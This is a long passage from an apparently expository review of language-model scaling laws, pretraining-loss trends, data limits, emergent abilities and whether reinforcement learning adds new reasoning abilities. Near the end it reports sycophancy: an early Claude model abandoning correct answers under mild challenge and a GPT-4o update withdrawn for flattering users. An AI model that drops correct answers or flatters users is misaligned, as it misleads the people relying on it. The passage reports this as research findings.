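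Suppose a team can use $6\times10^{20}$ operations to train a model. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model of 100 million parameters on a trillion tokens, a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or ten billion parameters on ten billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 2.64 for the first, 2.39 for the second and 2.50 for the third. The second has the lowest loss because the first has too few parameters and the third is trained on too little text.

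For Chinchilla the formula gives about 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would reach about 1.81.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann (2022) | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu (2024) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
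| Besiroglu (2024) | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

The larger model needs a hundred times the compute, about $5.9\times10^{25}$ operations, to reduce the loss by 0.12. The next hundredfold increase would reduce it by only 0.06. Scaling therefore has diminishing returns even when it works exactly as predicted.

The lower half of the table uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), in which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's data points from a figure and refitted the formula. They found that the published constants fitted those points poorly, and that the published error margins were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. With the new constants, the floor is 1.82, so no model of any size could reach the loss of 1.81 that the original constants predict for the larger model, which firms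 could build. The two predictions for Chinchilla itself differ by only 0.04, but long extrapolations depend heavily on the floor, which nobody can observe directly.

The constants also depend on the training method, which engineers keep improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute needed halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guesses that it falls by a factor of four a year, and Gundlach and colleagues find a factor of about three.

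A single company, Magic, claims a larger jump in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, where by its own measurement its recipe matches the losses of several open models with 16 to 29 times less compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than $10^{26}$ operations (reported by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, 2026, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*). That limit is less than twice the compute of the 700-billion-parameter model in the table, so raw pretraining compute explains only part of the difference between Chinchilla and the Claude models of 2026.

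### OpenAI's loss series, 2022–2026

In November 2026, as part of a proposal for shared limits on AI development, OpenAI published the losses of its base models from a four-year period. The series covers 13 released models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by an unreleased one. OpenAI measured them all on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning software, explains in an account of GPT-4.5 that public test questions tend to leak into training data. A firm can avoid this by testing on private code that it deliberately keeps out of the training data.

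The table gives the main levels and the abilities that OpenAI connects with them. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability OpenAI connects with the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Several models of 2026 | below 0.8 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
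| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Unreleased model | about 0.73 | 48% | None stated |
| Future models | 0.68–0.7 | 50–51% | New abilities, of a kind OpenAI cannot yet name |

The percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for a training loss, as ZeroEntropy, a company that publishes an explainer on perplexity, notes. There is a rough way to check this. In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI plotted the loss on a dataset taken from its codebase in bits per word, and GPT-4 came out a little above 1. A natural-log loss of 0.91 equals 1.31 bits, which fits. A loss of 0.91 bits would not fit, unless the test set has changed a good deal since. (With base-2 logarithms, the averages for GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 would be 53% and 59%.)

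The geometric mean probability given to the real next token thus rises from $e^{-0.91}\approx 0.40$ for GPT-4 to $e^{-0.76}\approx 0.47$ for GPT-6.2. A few real tokens given very low probability pull this mean down a lot. The gain of seven percentage points over three and a half years compounds with the length of the text. Over a typical 100 tokens of code, GPT-6.2 gives the real text $e^{15}$, or about three million, times the probability that GPT-4 gave it.

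OpenAI matched abilities to loss levels after the fact, using only a few models. Its best evidence comes from mathematics. Jakub Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and began getting answers to long-standing questions, one after another. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* retells the episode and adds that Pachocki expects more such surprises at losses between 0.68 and 0.7, possibly in areas where OpenAI isn't testing. This is better evidence than a list of milestones because OpenAI ran the same kind of test before and after the upgrade, but it hasn't shown that only the base model changed.

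### Why the curve steepened in 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since February 2026. For METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would have taken nearly seven years. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR puts it at four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

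If the faster rate continued from the unreleased model's 0.73, OpenAI's models would pass through the 0.68–0.7 range in early 2027. But that rate is based on less than a year of releases, and whether it is reasonable to extrapolate from it depends on what caused the change.

OpenAI credits mainly long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly AI's own help, though Free Press Journal reports that its latest models had "meaningful design input from AI". In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and solved the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity it had been unable to use before. If so, the steep part of the fall reflects OpenAI catching up, and the average rate over a longer period would be more sensible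 to extend. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-6.2, that average is about 0.04 a year.

Anthropic's data give gw some support. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the physicist behind the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), presenting it as a response to OpenAI's. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A firm without a two-year stall should show a weaker bend, as Anthropic's curve does. But 机器之心 reports another large drop for Anthropic's November internal model, so catching up may not fully explain the faster fall. The two firms used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

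Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written extensively on AI scaling, suspects that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. He also passes on a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o switched to one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary fits more text into each token, so there are fewer tokens and each is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needs 4% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.95, enough to hide more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

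If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, the trend before 2026 looks flatter than it was. Correcting for it would reduce the ratio of seven, but the switch can't explain the steep fall after February 2026, because GPT-4o came out long before then. Magic avoids the problem by reporting its loss in bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and OpenAI could do the same.

The choice of test text is a more serious limit. A model trained on more code will predict company code better, whether or not it predicts anything else better. A single held-out collection hides such differences, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark of 546 sources of English text and code. They found that models trained only on general web pages could predict some of those sources well and others badly. OpenAI's series has no such breakdown, so we can't tell from it whether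 prediction of medical notes or legal argument improved as fast as prediction of code.

Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test set either, which Pachocki lists among the weaknesses of the measure in a passage that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would have removed 58% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.65, but 25% if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects progress in loss to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, a slowdown in the curve would be compatible with both success and failure, and we could distinguish them only by testing the models' abilities.

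### The supply of human text

In Hoffmann's formula, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much text to make the best use of its training compute, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens.

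At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about $2.7\times10^{28}$ operations, about 270 times the figure that McCandlish gave as an upper limit for most of the Claude models of 2026. The data shortage would be some way off at that ratio, but it arrives sooner in practice because firms often train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

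The data shortage may also limit improvement in prediction less than it seems to. If developers stopped at 300 trillion tokens and only the models kept growing, Hoffmann's formula predicts that loss could fall to 0.04 above the floor, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla. This estimate is an indication at best, because it extends the formula to 200 times Chinchilla's data.

Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same data up to four times is almost as good as having four times the data. After that each pass adds less, and beyond about 16 there is little left to gain. (Meena's 164 passes look wasteful by this measure.)

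The other way to extend the supply of training text is to use synthetic data, which is text written by models. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the previous one's output and found that rare content disappeared first, then quality collapsed. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the collapse comes from discarding the human text. When they kept it and added the synthetic text, the models stayed stable. Keeping the human text is closer to what developers do.

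Qwen's developers, for example, had earlier models write mathematics and code for Qwen3's training. Synthetic data suits these subjects because a program can check much of the output and discard the errors, leaving correct worked solutions that no person had written. History and nursing have no such program, and a model can't write down facts it never learned. The scaling formulas don't help much in judging how much synthetic data can improve models, because they count tokens as though all came from the same kind of text, even though a million checked proofs are more useful for training than a million paraphrases of the same web page.

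### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's strongest evidence that falling loss will not determine what models can do comes from OpenAI's own figures. He compared them with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports the numbers.

| OpenAI model | Base-model loss | Capability index |
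|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference comes from reinforcement learning and the long reasoning it taught, neither of which lowers the base model's loss. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

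The table also contains some evidence that suggests loss matters when later training is broadly similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both conversational models without o1's training in reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores ten points higher. However, this comparison covers only two models, and the reasoning training that separates GPT-4o from o1 added more, about 15 points.

OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's similar one shows a matching change in trend. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. If OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 improved mainly in what they gained from extra tokens, and those of 2026 mainly in prediction, the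 indexes could have risen steadily throughout. METR published this as a research note, which receives less review than its reports. The researchers proposed the hypothesis to explain the loss and index curves, so those curves can't also confirm it.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Pachocki calls the abilities in his list emergent. Jason Wei and colleagues used the word in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In their examples, such as multi-step arithmetic, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. If abilities do appear this way, researchers can't predict them from the small training runs used to fit a scaling law.

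Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. If an arithmetic problem has a ten-token answer and is marked correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with probability $p$ solves it with probability $p^{10}$, as in LeCun's calculation about compounding errors.

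| Probability of each token being right | Probability of the whole answer being right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column can improve gradually across several model sizes while the right column stays near zero and then climbs. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

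This removes much of the mystery but less of the practical problem, because many jobs need an answer that is entirely correct. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with one wrong digit in ten. Some jumps may also remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value, whatever their size, even with scores that gave partial credit. This is the closest result in the research literature to Pachocki's list of levels. However, the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers identified the thresholds only after models had crossed them.

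### Predicting test scores

Forecasts of a model's scores on familiar tests can be better than guesswork. One common method first predicts the model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, then converts that loss into a score. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues used this method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, published at the end of 2024. They predicted the accuracy of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, using a series of small models that used about 1% of the larger models' compute. Their predictions for other tests were less accurate.

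The second step is less reliable because loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, while a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 20% and each alternative less will answer correctly. A larger model might give the right option 30% but one wrong option 40%, which would lower its loss on the right answer but make it answer incorrectly.

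In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Later that year Jakub Krajewski and colleagues were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted scores directly from training compute, without using the loss. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law worked well on several popular benchmarks for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

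The two findings are compatible because Krajewski's team controlled the recipe and chose well-behaved tests, while Lourie's team looked across many set-ups. A firm that keeps its recipe steady can probably forecast next year's score on this year's benchmark. It has a much weaker basis for forecasting performance on a task that no small model can do at all, because there is no trend to extend. Most of the work that separates current systems from AGI started out as tasks of this kind. Kaplan's figures from 2026 also show that later training can change a score substantially while the loss stays the same.

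### No term for general intelligence

A scaling law can forecast only a quantity that researchers have already measured on smaller models. To forecast general intelligence, they would need an agreed scale, scores for many models spread along it, and a stable relation between those scores and size, data or loss. The closest thing to such a scale is the AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed over that period. A line fitted to the AGI score against loss would therefore be almost vertical, and would implausibly predict that a tiny further fall in loss takes a model past 100 points.

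The falling loss is evidence against the idea, suggested by some press reports of disappointing training runs, that pretraining had stopped producing gains by 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest base models predict text better than their predecessors, and a better base model is a better starting point for later training. This supports one premise of the strict version of the claim, that the first stage of training still improves with more effort and compute. The strict version also requires this improvement to lead to AGI before the loss reaches its floor. No measurement so far shows what loss AGI would require, or that this loss is above the floor.

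A model with a low loss can still have specific failings. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' point that a low loss doesn't prove accuracy. A model that predicts people's writing perfectly will also predict their errors. The measurement also misses other failings, such as a lack of lasting memory. OpenAI computes its loss by running a finished model over a fixed body of code, so the figure would be the same whether the model learned a great deal or nothing from its first thousand days on a job.

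## Experiments on what dialogue training and reinforcement learning add

The gap in capability between GPT-4o and o3, whose base models predict text equally well, comes from training after pretraining. That training may create new abilities, or it may make the model reliable at things the base model could do only occasionally. Which it does matters for explaining much of recent progress because, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

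The strict version of the claim allows only dialogue training after pretraining, so it can be true only if the base model already has the abilities. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks creates new abilities, the success of reasoning models supports only the broad version. If it only makes existing abilities reliable, the strict version could still be true, but even under the broad version, no amount of reinforcement learning could take a model beyond what it gained in pretraining.

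### From text predictor to assistant

Early experiments on dialogue training suggested that models already had the abilities before the training. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the far larger GPT-3, which often didn't do what the prompt asked. The small model followed prompts better, though it can hardly have known more. Ouyang and colleagues also compared models of equal size. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of following instructions. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so GPT-3 already had part of what the tuning seemed to add.

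Chunting Zhou and colleagues took this further in *LIMA* (2023) by tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 example answers, most of them from forums such as Stack Exchange, without reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated the model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Each training example was a single exchange, yet 45% of the model's replies in longer conversations were rated excellent. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised that to 76%. Thirty dialogues can't teach a model much about the world or about how people talk, so it must have learned most of what it needed for these conversations in pretraining. Zhou's team concluded that nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from pretraining, and that tuning teaches it a style of reply.

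Human preference is a weak test of ability, though, because judges may like a fluent answer that is wrong. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Raters judged the tuned models competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had gained little or nothing over their base models on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. This is a reason to distrust the 43% as a measure of LIMA's ability, and it also supports Zhou's view that tuning adds little ability.

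OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the model's scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Multiple choice suits a base model, which only has to predict a letter. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for written answers, where a habit of following instructions would have helped the tuned model. On these multiple-choice questions, RLHF added almost nothing to what GPT-4 could recall or work out. This fits the strict version's account of where abilities come from, but it also suggests that dialogue training can't add much that pretraining left out.

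### Counting repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is harder to judge, because reasoning models solve problems that base models nearly always fail. To find out whether "nearly always" means "always", researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

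$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance over 100 attempts.

In a hypothetical test of ten problems, a base model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of six problems, a 1% chance on each of three others, and no chance on the last. Reinforcement learning raises the chance on each of the six to 90% and lowers the chance on each of the three to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
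|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 54% |
| 4 | 47% | 60% |
| 16 | 64% | 60% |
| 256 | 88% | 60% |

The trained model is three times as accurate on a single attempt, so it would be far more useful to anyone who needs an answer. But the base model can solve more of the problems if given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. As one model trained, its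 pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell.

An obvious objection is that many attempts allow many guesses. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one for 64% of the questions. To rule this out, Yue and colleagues read the working behind rare successes. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems within its reach in a set of school word problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Their check on AIME covered only six problems, five of which passed. Programming offers better evidence, because it is practically impossible to pass a full set of software tests by luck, and the curves crossed there too. (The programming models had already had some tuning before reinforcement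 learning, so that comparison doesn't start from a pure base model.)

A newer Qwen model behaves similarly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a run on Qwen3-14B that raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning solves essentially no problems that the base model couldn't already solve, but one model and 64 attempts per problem are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

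The distinction between sharpening existing skills and adding new ones may matter less on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, independently. Its chance of finishing is below one in a quadrillion, so no realistic number of attempts would produce a success. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, the model finishes about 60% of the time. Even if the training only sharpened 50 existing skills, the user would have a system that can complete a task the old one could not.

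### Reports of abilities beyond the base model

The usual training method has a built-in difficulty with problems the model can't yet solve. It samples a group of attempts at a problem, gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and compares that with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, all 16 attempts in a group fail 98% of the time.

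Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get round this. They sampled each problem up to 256 times to find the ones at the edge of a model's reach, tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of those, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 across five models was on average 9.8 points higher than in the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. This shows that a few dozen examples can be enough for reinforcement learning to start working on problems where it would otherwise have nothing to learn from, but not that it invents new ideas, since those came from the teacher.

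Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's solutions, can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. A small Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. But R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on a far larger base model, so the experiment doesn't show where R1's own abilities came from.

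Other researchers argue that Yue's runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a wide mix of reasoning tasks. They reported that it solved some tasks the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model was distilled from R1, so this is evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond its starting point, but not that it can go beyond what pretraining alone provides.

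Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found in a single experiment that reinforcement learning can either widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve. They trained Qwen and Gemma models of 14 and 12 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts in testing. Usually pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue's team had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

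The same team compared the strategies the models used on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model had not used on that question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's attempts used binary search, which is much faster. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model never uses such a strategy, since a strategy with a 5% chance per attempt would fail to appear 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that changing the frequency of existing strategies can by itself raise or lower pass@k.

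Pass@k may also miss cases where a model learns to combine skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and build expressions of unfamiliar shapes, though some deeply nested shapes remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports something similar for mathematics. Training on pairs of linked problems, where the answer to the first is used in the second, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%. This comparison is with reinforcement learning on single problems, so it doesn't show what the base model could have done with enough attempts.

 

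Even if everything o3 can do was latent in its base model, dialogue training alone did not bring it out, since GPT-4o had an equally good base model and stayed far behind. The strict version is therefore true only if dialogue training can make latent abilities usable, and on hard reasoning the firms have needed reinforcement learning for that.

### Returns to reinforcement-learning compute

The broad version depends on how far reinforcement learning can go. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a scaling law. For a fixed model and set of training problems, they found that the success rate $R$ follows an S-shaped curve in compute $C$:

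$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. $B$ sets how steep the curve is. When $B$ is 2, close to the value the team measured for its best recipe, three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 90% of that gain and ten times gives 99%.

When fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve closely predicted the second half. But the team's best recipe had a ceiling of about 61% on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so more compute would not have taken that model much higher. Calculating the network's final layer more precisely raised one recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%, and allowing longer reasoning also raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning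 compute.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord estimates how much compute such gains require at the frontier, starting from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in the compute used while answering raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a roughly similar rate, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

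He then estimates how much more compute is needed for an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that using 1,000 times as much compute to answer gives a similar benefit. The o1 charts imply that reinforcement learning needs an increase with twice as many zeros, or 1,000,000 times as much compute.

Firms could accept poor returns from scaling reinforcement learning while it used little compute. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If the share is 1%, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about 9% to total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Based on its launch chart for Grok 4, xAI seemed to have reached that point in July 2025.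 Ord expected other firms to make one or two more large increases that added little to their total compute, and then no more.

The estimate of a million is much less certain than the comparison of the two o1 charts. It is based partly on a study of board games, and OpenAI has not published the reinforcement-learning compute for GPT-5, so we can't use GPT-5's scores to confirm the trend. The estimate also assumes that the training method and base model stay roughly the same, while Khatri's results show that improving either can greatly reduce the compute needed. Ord wrote that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's base models have improved sharply since then.

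Measurements from 2026 haven't overturned Ord's picture. Microsoft AI (2026) claims "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, and Meta reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model. In a log-linear climb, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Ord read the same pattern from OpenAI's charts. The firms' claims are evidence about how long the climb lasts, but they don't show whether the compute it requires is cheap.

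Cheng and colleagues tested how well such trends extrapolate. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear forecast, but the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Forecasts were good for mathematics and less reliable for programming and planning.

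Ord attributes the high cost to how little information reinforcement learning gives a model to learn from. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), on the site of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that each token still supplies about 3 bits of information late in pretraining. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, and only when the model succeeds half the time. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and a hundredth of that for an attempt of a million. He adds that these are upper limits on learning, that partial credit could raise them, and that a bit about whether an answer is right may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a forum comment.

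From this he suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skill. Pretraining on everything people write improved models in areas that nobody had targeted, and he expects fewer such surprises from training on selected tasks. If he is right, high scores in mathematics and programming are weaker evidence of general ability than they were for GPT-4. Cheng's experiment gives mixed evidence on this. Training on mathematics improved both Qwen and Gemma at mathematics, but on many other subjects the same data made one model better and the other worse.

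Better pretraining and more reinforcement learning may work together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained models on records of human chess and then applied reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining kept improving success over many attempts. Pachocki has questioned whether the two should count as separate stages. According to The Decoder, he told Nature that reasoning models "don't learn how to think in a vacuum". If firms merge the two stages, the strict and broad versions will be harder to tell apart.

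### What dialogue training can cost

Training a model to please people can make it worse at judging what is true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked assistants factual questions, then challenged correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" One early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers traced part of the problem to the preference data, in which people tended to favour replies that matched their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users.

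An assistant that abandons correct answers under mild pressure can't be trusted to work independently. But the model gave the correct answer before it was challenged, so the problem is what the reward encouraged, which developers can change.

RLHF also worsened GPT-4's calibration, which is how closely the probability a model gives an answer matches how often that answer is right. On part of the MMLU exam questions, OpenAI measured an average mismatch of 0.7 percentage points before RLHF and 7.4 after it. Calibration matters for deciding when to check an answer or ask for help. Some of the lost information can be recovered. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF could state their confidence in words more accurately than their token probabilities reflected it, often with about half the error.

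InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading and translation, though Ouyang's team recovered much of the lost performance by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. These drawbacks are small compared with the gains in usefulness, and none looks like a barrier to general intelligence.

### Small open models and unpublished large runs

Most of the pass@k experiments use models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because outsiders can obtain those and afford to train them. Many use Qwen, and their results may overstate how much of reinforcement learning's effect comes from bringing out abilities the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues gave a Qwen mathematics model rewards at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29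 for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out habits the model already had. They mostly failed to improve models from other families.

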